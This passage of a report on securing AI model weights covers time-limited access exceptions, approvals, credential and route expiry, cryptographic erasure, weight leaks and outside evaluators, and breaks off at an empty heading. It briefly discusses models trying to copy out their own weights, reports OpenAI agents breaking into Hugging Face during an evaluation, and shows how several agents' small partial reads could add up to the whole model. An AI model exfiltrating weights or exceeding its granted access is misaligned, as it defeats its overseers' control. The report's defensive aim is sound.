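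If the approver had granted the original request, the engineer could have had the model on an outside test cluster by 3 a.m. and perhaps found the fault by half past four. The careful route delayed her by about an hour because the tools were ready. Without them it would have delayed her by days, and the approver would almost certainly have given her the whole store. The developer therefore settles most of these decisions months earlier, when it chooses whether to build the checksum service and keep a stand-in model ready.

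### What the grant should record

When only raw access will do, the approver issues a grant. Its record should be specific enough that a stranger could later tell whether the access is still needed and remove it. Here is one for a partial read in the example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why results differ from layer 60 on the new chips |
| Named owner | The engineer on call, with her team lead as deputy |
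| Exact files | The four files that hold layer 60 of version 14, about 20 GB |
| Destination | One named debugging machine inside the protected environment |
| Permitted operations | Read only; no onward copying, no granting access to others |
| End date | Friday, 6 p.m. |
| Compensating controls | A second engineer present; an alert if the machine sends out more than 1 MB |
| Clean-up proof | Evidence that the permission, credential, route and copy are gone, checked by someone other than the owner |

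An engineer in a hurry will find the "Exact files" entry hardest to complete. If she cannot say which files she needs, she should go back to the summary statistics, which exist to narrow that down. A grant for a whole folder would also cover every version that the developer adds later.

The owner has to be a person, because a project can end without anyone noticing that it owned a grant. If the owner leaves, the deputy takes over the grant or closes it. Limiting "permitted operations" to downloads would have reduced the damage from the link that Microsoft's researchers published, since visitors needed only to download files. The end date should depend on the task rather than a default in the form, and it has little effect unless software enforces it.

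A compensating control is an extra safeguard that the approver requires because the grant waives a normal one. It should address the same danger as the safeguard it replaces. If the grant opens a route around the outbound limit, the compensating control has to cap or monitor the data sent over that route. Extra security training for the holder would not do this.

### Two approvers, and what to do in an emergency

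Requiring two people to approve a grant means that a thief has to bribe, threaten or fool both. This works best if one approver understands the work well enough to judge whether a stand-in for the weights would be enough. The other should come from the security team, because a colleague on the serving team will share the requesting engineer's wish to get the model running again.

Thiergart and colleagues want at least one approver of any operation on the weights to be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also want technology to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither approver can unlock the weights alone. The US standards agency NIST, whose catalogue of controls their draft builds on, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the rule, whether with a "force"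 option in the software or by opening the files directly.

An attacker who has taken over several employees' devices can supply both approvals. For SL4, RAND therefore proposes a delay of at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the weights interface's code, so that other staff have time to see the change and block it. A developer could sensibly apply the same delay to changes to the outbound limit's settings.

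A fault at 2 a.m. cannot wait 24 hours, so organisations create emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. RAND was particularly worried about it. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people in operations, legal or compliance roles may be able to reach everything, including all the encryption keys. Some of these people are not technical, which makes them easier to fool. An urgent message in the middle of the night is also what an impostor would send. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Uber, in which an attacker deceived staff and got past the second login check.

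Emergency access usually lets one person act immediately while others check the log afterwards. This is reasonable when the organisation can undo a mistake, but it cannot undo the theft of a weight file, and a later review would only establish when the theft happened. An emergency can therefore justify skipping the second approver for a read inside the protected environment, but not for opening a fast route out of it.

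Within that limit, emergency access should still need one approver other than the requester, and the approver should call the requester back on a known number. Access should expire automatically after a few hours. The system should alert the security team at once and keep a log that the person with access cannot edit. The next working day, someone who was not involved should compare the log with the stated purpose and check the clean-up. If the engineer still needs access, she should apply again with two approvers.

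The developer also has to define in advance what counts as an emergency. NIST advises caution about requiring two-person approval when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. Garbled answers from a chatbot are expensive and embarrassing, but they usually do not meet that standard.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built to send each access request to the approvers named in a policy. The policy can be strict or flexible, depending on what the request is for. Access to storage that contains model weights needs several approvers, and grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless someone renews them.

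OpenAI also put GPT-4 into AccessManager to suggest roles (ready-made sets of permissions) to staff looking for access to a particular resource. This was meant to steer them away from broad, generic roles. The requester checks the suggestion, and the approvers check it again where the policy requires more than one approver. This addresses a weakness in the night-time example, where neither the engineer nor the approver could tell which files mattered. A wrong suggestion carries little risk as long as the approvers actually read it.

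The company wrote that research needs infrastructure that can change quickly, and that in some cases it is "vital to allow exceptions with appropriate compensating controls". It did not say who approves the exceptions, how long they last, how many were open, or whether renewing a grant takes the same approvals as issuing one. The last omission matters because a careless renewal caused most of the harm in the case of Microsoft's storage link.

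OpenAI has since published little about exceptions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, covers unreleased weights. It lists approval by several people, detailed logging, rate-limited and monitored access through interfaces, and regular reviews of who has access. The list is not exhaustive, and it mentions neither expiry dates nor exceptions.

### When an AI agent makes the request

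AI agents now do much of the debugging and research at the leading developers, so a 2 a.m. request for raw access may come from a program. OpenAI's undated job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes plans to extend AccessManager to cover the "lifecycles" of agents as well as people. People would delegate permissions to agents for particular actions and a limited time. Records would attribute each action to whoever took it, and nobody would share credentials. For both people and agents, OpenAI wants to replace broad standing privileges with access that depends on risk, and to make break-glass access exceptional. These are aims for a future hire, and the advertisement doesn't show how much of the system exists.

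Limiting a permission to a specific action matters more for an agent than for a person. An engineer with read access to a folder will probably open only the two files she needs, but an agent may try everything the permission allows, and can do so in minutes. Sharing credentials among agents would be worse, because nobody could tell from the log which of several hundred agents had read a file.

A team of agents could also file two hundred requests for access a night, each small and reasonable, where one engineer might file two. Approvers who face that many will start to approve them without reading. Summary statistics and reviewed jobs suit agents well, since a program can check a request for a fixed statistic without a human. Any request for raw access should still go to two people, and a named person should own the grant. The system should also count partial reads across all the agents working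 for that owner, because fifty agents could each take 2 percent of the model and together take the whole model.

An agent may also be asking for its own weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft includes no measures specific to it. No AI model should therefore count as one of the two approvers, even if it is good at spotting overly broad requests.

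In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Fairly quickly, it restored a limited and more secure path for running code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. It has also reduced standing privileges in its research environment.

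### Designs that rule out most requests

At the highest security level, the engineer in the night-time example could not open a debugger on the real model, because Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves. She would have to wait while staff tested and signed each script. If that took two hours and she had six guesses about the fault, trying them one after another would take twelve hours. In an interactive session, she might try all six in one hour. Under the draft, she could still experiment freely in the rest of the isolated network, which is where a stand-in model would go.

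RAND's SL3 instead lets engineers run any code they like on the weights in a sealed room. That design relies on the walls and the searches at the door, whereas the SL5 draft also guards against the code and the people typing it. The sealed room is much better for diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, which is an argument for having one at any developer that does not yet face the most capable states.

The SL5 draft allows large transfers only on encrypted physical media. At RAND's SL4 limit, sending a 2 TB model over the network would take 20 years, while a courier could take it to another site in a day.

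Moving the weights on a drive also lets staff count each transfer and leaves no network route open that someone could forget to close. The drive still holds a full copy after the transfer, so the grant record should name the drive, say who holds the key (which should travel separately), and require proof that someone wiped or destroyed the drive afterwards. Drives work poorly when sites must exchange data constantly. Training one model at several sites, for example, might mean carrying updates between them daily, an idea that Thiergart and colleagues call speculative.

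RAND's top security level is stricter about what people may carry out. Devices used to take information out of the isolated network can hold at most 1% of the model's size, or 20 GB in this example, and no more than 50 GB in total may leave each month. The weights may leave only inside a sealed hardware module that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such module in 2024.

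At RAND's SL5, the security of the weights takes priority over keeping the system running, and staff must follow the policy even when the service is down. In RAND's example, they may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to debug a critical production fault. There is also no emergency way to recover a lost key, so data that only that key can unlock is lost permanently. A company that sells access to its model would find these rules hard to accept, because an outage cuts off its customers. They are easier to accept for a laboratory that uses the model internally, since an outage there delays only its own research.

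### The objection that refusals backfire

Many engineers would object that strict refusal slows research and drives people to workarounds, which are worse than exceptions because nobody records them. There is evidence that refusal slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely. OpenAI admits that its new requirements in 2026 brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, and a significant number of workloads were still paused in August. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* acknowledges that strict limits on outgoing data can also harm legitimate users.

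There is less evidence for workarounds, but they are plausible. RAND notes that an organisation may have several untracked copies of its weights because researchers copy them to another server to work on them. It does not say whether strict rules or a lack of rules led them to do so.

The best reply to this objection is that a developer can refuse the raw file and still answer the question behind the request. People look for workarounds when a process stops their work, but the engineer in the example found her fault in three and a half hours without one. OpenAI's approach in 2026 is consistent with this, since it first restored a narrow path for running code and dealt with the harder cases one by one. Workarounds are also harder than the objection assumes, because only the few people who already have raw access have anything to copy.

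Alternatives to raw access work least well for research into a model's inner workings. A researcher there often does not know what she is looking for, so she cannot request a statistic or write the right script in advance, and a model with random weights has no learned structure for her to study. She needs a full copy of the weights in a sealed room, an approach RAND considers promising but expensive and hard to scale. A developer can reduce the number of people who need such a room by applying its strictest rules only to its most capable models and letting researchers develop their methods on weaker ones. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests reserving strict rules in this way for outbound limits.

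## Making an exception end: permissions, credentials, routes and copies

An end date in a grant record does not by itself remove the permission, credential, route or copy. These belong to different systems, so each has to be ended in its own way. The large cloud providers offer good tools for ending permissions and most credentials. The developer has to do some of the work of closing routes itself. Copies are the hardest to remove, because deleting a file often leaves other versions of it behind.

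### Permissions that lapse unless someone renews them

Many organisations end temporary access by opening a ticket for an administrator to remove the permission on a certain date. If the administrator is on holiday, or does not know what the permission is for, the access continues. With a time-limited role, the system withdraws the access on the due date unless someone acts to keep it.

NIST's rule on temporary and emergency accounts calls for systems to remove or disable them automatically after a set period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator", according to the text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary And Emergency Account Management*. Each organisation chooses the period. The US defence department's configuration guides for Apple computers, which the security company Tenable lists, use 72 hours. FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services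 for federal use, allows at most 96 hours from last use, according to Cloudaware's *AC-2(2) Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management (M)(H)*.

Counting a grant's time limit from its last use works for a person who logs in during an emergency and then stops, but not for a service account with a regular job. The nightly test in the earlier example would restart a 96-hour clock every night, so the account would never expire. A grant for weights should therefore run from the day of approval.

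A migration can take two weeks, far longer than these limits. Five grants of 72 hours would cover it, but approvers who saw the same request every three days would soon stop reading it. One grant for the length of the work seems better, provided the holder can end it early.

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a tool that works this way. An administrator sets up an entitlement, which specifies who can request a role, how long a grant can last and who must approve it. After approval, the tool adds the role to the access list with a time condition and removes it when the time is up. The holder can also give up the role early, so an engineer who finds the fault on day four doesn't have to keep the access for ten more days.

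Google Cloud warns that the tool may not work as expected if anything else changes the entries it manages. Configuration software that rewrites whole access lists can make such changes, as can an engineer who edits an entry by hand.

The entitlement can also remain after it is no longer needed. Google Cloud suggests letting service accounts raise their own access only when a task requires it. The nightly test could then hold its role for perhaps an hour a night. But if the entitlement needs no approval, anyone who takes over the service account can still get the role at any time by requesting it. The developer should delete the entitlement when the exception ends.

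In Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator can remove a permission and still leave the access in place, because the permission may be attached to the holder's role, to the storage bucket, or to both. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a holder who loses the permission on the role can still use one on the bucket, unless the administrator adds an explicit refusal. Access that a team opened for convenience, like the whole engineering group's read access to the conversion bucket, may well have been granted on the bucket.

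### Credentials that expire

Unlike an access key, a short-lived token stops working by itself. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, such tokens last between 15 minutes and 36 hours. Tokens for a role last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. If the engineer on call pastes a one-hour token into the incident chat, it will have expired by the time a thief reads the chat the next day.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token can be used, but not how long a program keeps its access. A program with a permanent permission can request a new token every hour, so the developer still has to revoke the permission.

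Ending a token early is possible but clumsy. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks every token issued under a role before the button is clicked. This cuts off everyone using the role, and they may lose unsaved work. Anyone still entitled to the role can get a new token immediately, and long-term keys keep working. A developer can avoid disrupting other users by creating a separate role for each exception.

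When several people must share a role, the system can mark each session with its holder's identity. The holder cannot change the mark, which remains even if they use the session to take on a second role. An administrator can then block just that person.

All three large clouds let a user create a signed link, which opens a stored file for anyone who has the link. They differ in how long a link can last and how an administrator can cancel it.

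| Type of link | Longest life | How to end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon presigned URL | 7 days | Revoke the credential that signed it |
| Google signed URL | 7 days, or 12 hours with a key that Google manages | Replace the signing key |
| Azure user-delegation token | 7 days | It ends with the delegation key that signed it |
| Azure service token tied to a stored policy | Whatever the policy allows | Delete the policy |
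| Azure account token | Unlimited, unless an administrator enforces a limit | Replace the account key, which cancels every token it signed |

An Amazon presigned link covers a single file. If the 2 TB model is split into 400 equal files, a thief with one link gets 5 GB, or 0.25% of the model. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, a link also stops working when the credential that signed it does, even if the link's own expiry date is later. The storage service checks that date only when a download starts, so someone with all 400 links could start every download one minute before the links expire and finish afterward.

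Google Cloud limits links made with its command-line tool to 12 hours if they are signed with a key that Google manages, because that key may not stay valid for longer. To make a link that lasts seven days, the user can sign with a private key stored in a file, but that file is itself a long-lived credential, and anyone who copies it can make more links.

**Azure's account tokens.** The link that exposed the private files of Microsoft's AI researchers was an account token. When Wiz described the case in 2023, tokens of this kind could last forever. Administrators can now enforce a maximum lifetime on all three kinds of Azure token, according to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*.

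The limit has two settings. "Block" refuses any token whose lifetime exceeds the limit or that has no start date. "Log", the default, lets the request through and records a warning if the administrator has also turned on logging. A seven-day limit set to "Block" would have stopped the researchers' link from working after its renewal to 2051, whereas the default would have let the downloads continue.

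Even "Block" limits only how long each token lasts, so someone with the account key can make a new seven-day token every week. It does not apply to service tokens tied to a stored policy. An administrator may also have to replace the account keys before turning the limit on. Replacing them breaks existing tokens, which gives a busy team a reason to delay.

Microsoft recommends user-delegation tokens, which last at most seven days and are secured by a person's own login. Service tokens are easier to cancel, because an administrator can delete the stored policy behind them without touching the account key. Microsoft says changes to a stored policy can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. According to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*, neither account tokens nor user-delegation tokens can use stored policies.

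The safest course for a weights store is to rule out account tokens. Wiz suggests blocking the operation that reveals the account keys, then replacing the keys, so that only user-delegation tokens work.

A company can also limit the age of links across all its storage. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) gives a rule that refuses any link more than 15 minutes old, with a tag that exempts accounts that need longer. The tag has no end date, and anyone allowed to set tags can grant exemptions, so AWS advises controlling who can set them. A developer that uses such tags should treat each one as an exception, with an owner and an expiry date.

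### Routes with an end date

OpenAI's research environment blocks outbound traffic except to destinations on an allow-list. Where it can, the company keeps the list short by using private links, which connect two networks without crossing the internet. In an environment like this, an exception that needs a route adds an entry to the list.

Ordinary firewall entries have no end date, so the developer has to supply one. It can keep the entries in a file, each with an owner and an expiry, and have a program rebuild the firewall's rules from the file every hour, leaving out expired ones. OpenAI already does part of this by storing its infrastructure configuration as code and enforcing it automatically, usually several times a day. This enforcement deletes rules that someone added by hand, but it also restores an old exception for as long as its entry stays in the file. OpenAI has not said whether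 its entries expire.

If the rebuilding program crashes, expired routes stay open, so the security team needs an alert when a run is late. Many firewalls check a rule only when a connection opens, so a transfer already under way can continue after the rule is removed. The program should therefore close any open connections at the end date, which would also stop the 400 downloads that began just before the links expired.

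The developer can also make credentials work only over a particular network route. Amazon's storage service, for example, can refuse all requests from outside a named network. A token stolen during the exception will then not work from the thief's own machine.

### Copies that become unreadable

Deleting a weight file often leaves it recoverable. If the storage service keeps version history, a deletion may only hide the latest version. A snapshot, which records the contents of a disk at one moment, still includes files that staff deleted afterwards. Replication may have put another copy in a different region, and a nightly backup may hold one too. The person who deletes the file usually doesn't control any of these copies.

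*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) updated NIST's 2014 advice on destroying stored data. According to NIST's July 2025 public draft, older methods no longer suffice. Overwriting can miss parts of a flash drive because the drive keeps spare cells that ordinary write commands cannot reach, and cloud customers have no access to the physical disks. The only workable method in the cloud, according to the draft, may be cryptographic erase, in which the owner encrypts the data before storing it and later destroys the key. Destroying the key usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the file.

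Each temporary copy of the weights needs its own encryption key, so that the developer can destroy that key when the exception ends without losing the model. Destroying it also makes snapshots and old versions of the copy unreadable, wherever they are, as long as they still depend on that key. Replicas and backups may not depend on it, because some services encrypt them again under a different key. The developer should therefore turn off replication and backup for the temporary copy on the first day.

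The draft gives conditions for relying on the method:

- The owner must have encrypted all the data before storing it. If somebody turned on encryption later, unencrypted remnants may survive on the disk.
- The owner must destroy every copy of the key, including copies in backups or with a third party.
- The key's location must be known.

Cloud customers usually keep their keys in a service separate from the storage. The older guidance was less clear about whether such keys were acceptable, and NIST (2025) announced that the final edition clarifies when they potentially are.

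When a user schedules a key for deletion in Amazon's key service, the key stops working at once, but the service destroys it only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, according to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*. If people need an encrypted copy until day 14 and its key is scheduled for deletion that day, the copy becomes unreadable immediately, but the key still exists until at least day 21. A user can cancel the deletion until then, according to AWS's *KMS / Client / schedule_key_deletion*, so the copy is only as safe during the wait as the accounts that can cancel.

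Some AWS encryption keys have replicas in several regions, and any surviving replica can still decrypt the data. AWS also lets customers import keys they made themselves. It warns that deleting an imported key's material is reversible because the customer can import it again, so the developer also has to destroy its own original.

Destroying an encryption key does not affect weights that somebody has already decrypted. A storage service normally decrypts a file when an authorised reader downloads it, so everyone who downloaded the weights during the exception has a readable copy. The machine that ran the model may also have left the weights in a crash dump. A four-bit version made by a conversion job is a new file, encrypted with whatever key its own bucket uses, so it may also stay readable.

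The developer can reduce this problem by letting only one or two named machines use the key and encrypting those machines' disks and any output with the same key. The key service logs which accounts requested decryption, which gives staff a list of places to search. The log cannot prove that nobody copied the weights elsewhere from those places.

### A two-week migration, day by day

The developer whose cloud contract is ending has to move 500 versions of a 2 TB model from Amazon's cloud to Google's over a 10 Gbit/s route. The approvers grant a two-week exception, starting on a Thursday so that day 14 falls on a Wednesday, when staff are at work.

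| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1, Thursday | Staff create the roles, the route and a staging bucket for packing files, all ending at noon on day 14. They turn off backup, replication and version history for the bucket. They send one version across, then switch everything off to test the ending. |
| 2, Friday | The bulk copying starts at 9 a.m. |
| 5, Monday | About 160 versions should have arrived by 9 a.m. |
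| 11, Sunday | The copying finishes at about 3 p.m. |
| 12, Monday | Staff finish comparing checksums and move users to the new site. At noon they disable the old store's keys for 24 hours. |
| 13, Tuesday | Staff repair whatever stopped working. |
| 14, Wednesday | At noon everything lapses. Someone outside the team collects the proof in the afternoon. |
| 21, Wednesday | Amazon destroys the keys. |

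The check on day 5 matters because the copying takes more than nine of the fourteen days. If the route runs at half speed, only about 80 versions will have arrived by then. The team still has nine days to find a faster route or ask the approvers for more time, instead of asking on the last morning.

Staff rehearse ending the exception on day 1, when doing so is easy. Only one version has moved, nobody depends on the new arrangement yet, and the people who built it remember how. If one of the switches doesn't work, they can fix it before the other 499 versions follow.

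On day 14 the team has six things to end:

| What must be gone | How it ends | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the old store | A date condition on the role takes effect, and staff add an explicit refusal to the bucket | A read with a valid token, from a machine inside Amazon's cloud, fails |
| Permission to write to the new store | Google's tool withdraws the role | The entry in the audit log, and a failed test write from inside Google's cloud |
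| Credentials | One-hour tokens run out | At 1 p.m. a token saved just before noon produces an "expired" error, and the migration account has no long-term keys |
| Route | The program drops the entry at both ends and cuts open connections | Test connections fail from each end |
| Staging copy | Staff delete the files and schedule the key for deletion | A list of files, old versions, snapshots and backups in every region is empty, and the key refuses to decrypt |
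| Old store | Staff schedule its keys for deletion | An account that used to read the store can no longer do so |

Each test has to fail because of the specific control it checks. If the route is closed, a read from Google's side will fail even if the permission is intact, and the checker may wrongly record both as removed. The permission tests therefore run from inside each cloud, where they need no route. The checker also reads the error message, because "expired" refers to the token and "access denied" refers to the permission.

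The last two rows need a second check on day 21, when the key service's records should show that the keys no longer exist. The migration team may have broken up by then, so the grant should stay open until its named owner or deputy has seen those records. Google's tool deletes its record of a grant 30 days after the grant ends, so the checker should save the audit log entry with the grant.

The seven-day wait also lets staff cancel the deletion and run the model from the old store if the new site fails on day 17. At the list price used earlier, keeping 500 encrypted versions for the extra week costs a little under $5,000. Cancelling makes the 500 versions readable again, so it should require two approvers, like any other bulk access.

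This plan assumes that the developer encrypted the old versions when it first stored them. If it did not, destroying the keys would be little evidence that the weights are gone. The team would have to delete every file, version and snapshot, and rely on the provider's assurances that its disks no longer hold the data.

### Expiry and outages

The main objection to automatic expiry is that sooner or later it will switch off something that people depend on. Vendors' documents support this. Microsoft warns that a limit of less than three days on Azure's tokens stops its File Sync service from renewing its token, which interrupts synchronisation. AWS says that its 15-minute rule might have no effect on a system, cause occasional failures or make the system unusable, depending on the system's design.

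An engineer can restore a lapsed role within minutes, but nobody can undo the theft of a weight file. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't apply to destroying a key. Staff who destroy the wrong key can lose a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. They should therefore take the steps they can reverse first, and destroy keys only after someone has checked that a good copy of the model exists elsewhere.

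Outages also lead people to set distant end dates, as in the conversion example. Preventing disruption when access expires is therefore worth the effort, and developers have three common ways to do it.

**Warnings.** An email a week before the end date and another the day before give the owner time to finish. Google's tool sends an email when a grant ends, but its list of notices includes none beforehand, so the developer may have to build these warnings. The larger problem is that warnings go only to the people on record, so the evaluation team that quietly began to read the conversion team's bucket would not get one. The developer can also warn every account that has read the copy in the past month, but mail to a service account often goes unread.

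**Trial disabling.** Switching access off for a day, while the people who can repair things are at work, finds users nobody listed. In Amazon's cloud, staff can disable a key without deleting it, as the migration team does on day 12. The trial causes a small outage, and it finds only users that request access that day. It misses a monthly report that runs on another day and a backup system that starts only in an emergency. It also misses a server that already has the weights in memory, which will keep working until somebody restarts it, perhaps weeks later. Amazon's record of when someone last used a key can miss the same users.

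Microsoft's "Log" setting allows a less disruptive trial because it records which tokens would have failed without stopping them, and Microsoft recommends starting with it. This trial needs an end date too, because the setting doesn't change to "Block" automatically, and an administrator who has seen the warnings for a year may decide that they are harmless.

The engineer on call can be allowed to extend a grant once, by 72 hours, without further approval, so that she has an alternative to setting an end date decades away. The extension should cover only what broke. For example, if an unlisted evaluation job fails on day 14 of the migration, staff can restore its access to the one model version it needs at the old site and keep the 10 Gbit/s route closed. This requires a separate key for each version, since cancelling the deletion of a shared key would reopen all 500 versions.

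People will learn to treat the extended date as the real deadline, so a two-week grant will usually last seventeen days. That is tolerable if the system blocks a second extension and sends any further request to two approvers as a new grant.

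## Handling copies held by partners and outside evaluators

During the migration between clouds, the developer had accounts on both, so its own staff could test whether the permissions, credentials, route and old copies still worked. A developer that gives its weights to another organisation usually cannot do this, because the copy is on machines that the partner administers. The developer cannot switch off the partner's access on the end date, watch how the partner's staff use the file, or search the partner's disks and backups afterwards. Unless it arranges stronger controls in advance, it has only the partner's promise that access will end on time.

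How much better it can do depends on who administers the machines and who holds the keys that decrypt the weights.

| Arrangement | Who administers the machines | Who holds the keys | What the developer can do on the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider serves the model to customers | The provider | The developer, usually through the provider's own key service | Cancel the keys and rely on the provider to honour this |
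| A customer or government runs the model on its own site | The customer | Either side, depending on the contract | Stop supplying the keys, if it kept them |
| An early-access partner receives the weights | The partner | The partner | Ask the partner to delete them |
| An evaluator studies the model without receiving the weights | The developer | The developer | Close the evaluator's accounts |

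Keeping the keys does not fully protect the weights, because a machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and on an ordinary server the administrator can copy them from memory while the model runs. A cloud provider could do this too. Developers accept the risk because a provider that stole from its customers would endanger its whole business, but they still depend on the provider's staff and old systems being secure.

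### Two leaks by people who had permission

Both known leaks of shared weights occurred when partners held complete copies. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that it matched or beat much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests. Other large companies let outsiders use their newest models only through a website or a programming interface, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights. It reviewed applications from academics, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

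In early March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass it on to others. Someone then suggested on Meta's GitHub page that the company add the link there. The largest version takes up about 130 GB at two bytes per weight, so an outbound limit of 100 kB per second would have stretched one download to 15 days, but such a limit doesn't help when the developer wants people to download the file.

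According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its strategy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and a GitHub repository that it complained about went offline. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had not removed the unique identifier Meta had put in the files to trace leaks, and that the torrent was still working days later. If so, Meta could have identified whose copy had leaked, but it could not have retrieved the copies that strangers already had.

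Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, arguing that the company should have known the weights would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an interface or a restricted environment on its own machines.

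The second leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. On about 28 January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The instructions for using it matched those for Mistral's models, and it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark, so people guessed where it came from. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the confirmation by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. (Quantised means stored with fewer bits per weight, and a watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a copy.)

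Mistral had trained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work quickly with a few selected customers. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and they were still there when VentureBeat published its article. By then somebody had converted the quantised version into an unquantised one. The conversion cannot restore the lost precision, but it makes the model easier to train further, so giving a partner only a compressed copy is weak protection. The Decoder, a German news site, reported that in early tests the leaked model did at least as well as Mistral's best public model.

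An end date would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, which happened within days of the announcement. Sharing the weights with fewer recipients, or giving access through an interface, might have prevented it. An end date might have helped Mistral. According to Mensch, the model's initial training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, and the customer still had a copy four months later, when Mensch already considered the model old. Nobody has said whether the customer should have deleted the copy by then.

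Both companies were relaxed about their weights. Meta published LLaMA's successor for general download later in 2023, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed the leaked model "quite openly". The two leaks are therefore poor evidence of how carefully a partner would treat a model that its developer considered dangerous, but they do show that one person at one recipient can leak a model.

### Evaluators who work without a copy

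Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, hidden goals or weak safeguards. They have a strong case for deep access, because someone who can only send questions and read the answers may misjudge why a model behaves as it does. The EU's Code of Practice commits signatories to give them sufficient access but does not define "sufficient".

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out which risks come with which access. Their paper, for the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts and had support from Google. It distinguishes three levels:

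- Black-box access lets the evaluator send requests and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, and may allow fine-tuning.
- White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when an evaluator can read the model's internals and medium when the evaluator can only query it. They also rate access persistence, meaning access that stays active after the authorised period. They rate it medium for query access, because someone who can question a model for long enough can extract a good deal of information about it, and high for access to the computing infrastructure, because that access is the hardest to detect and revoke. They mark it as not applicable for reading the weights.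 This makes sense if the evaluator reads the weights through an account on the developer's machines and the developer closes the account, but an evaluator who has a copy has the most persistent access of all.

In the cited example of access persistence, an Anthropic contractor left a folder of guidance for training work open to anyone with the link. The problem was a misconfigured folder rather than an account that outlived its purpose, which suggests there are few public cases of partner access outlasting its term.

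Evaluators can get deep access to a model without holding a copy of its weights. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 through a programming interface. Its access included the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, which developers often hide from customers (METR, 2026). When such a test ends, no weight file remains on the evaluator's machines, but the developer still has to close accounts, and the evaluator has to protect or delete its records of the model's answers.

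Developers have since begun bringing evaluators onto their own premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff will work under rules that include a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

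An outside evaluator can have employee-level access without being able to read the weights, because at RAND's SL3 and above most employees cannot read them either. If she needs to run her own tools on the weights, she can use the sealed room that the developer keeps for its own researchers. When her four months of access end, the developer takes back her laptop and badge.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this arrangement allows deeper assessments under stronger security controls. It also recommends continuous assessments, which seems to conflict with end dates on access. A developer can do both by granting each evaluator access for a few months at a time and requiring the evaluator's organisation to request each renewal. An evaluator who has moved to other work then loses access when the grant expires, even if the assessment continues.

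This security makes evaluators somewhat less independent, because the developer owns the machines they work on and decides what they can open. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and many safety researchers told NPR that it fell far short of the promise. A developer has good security reasons to keep the weights in its building, but those reasons don't justify refusing to let evaluators work in a sealed room there.

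### The Mythos Preview incident

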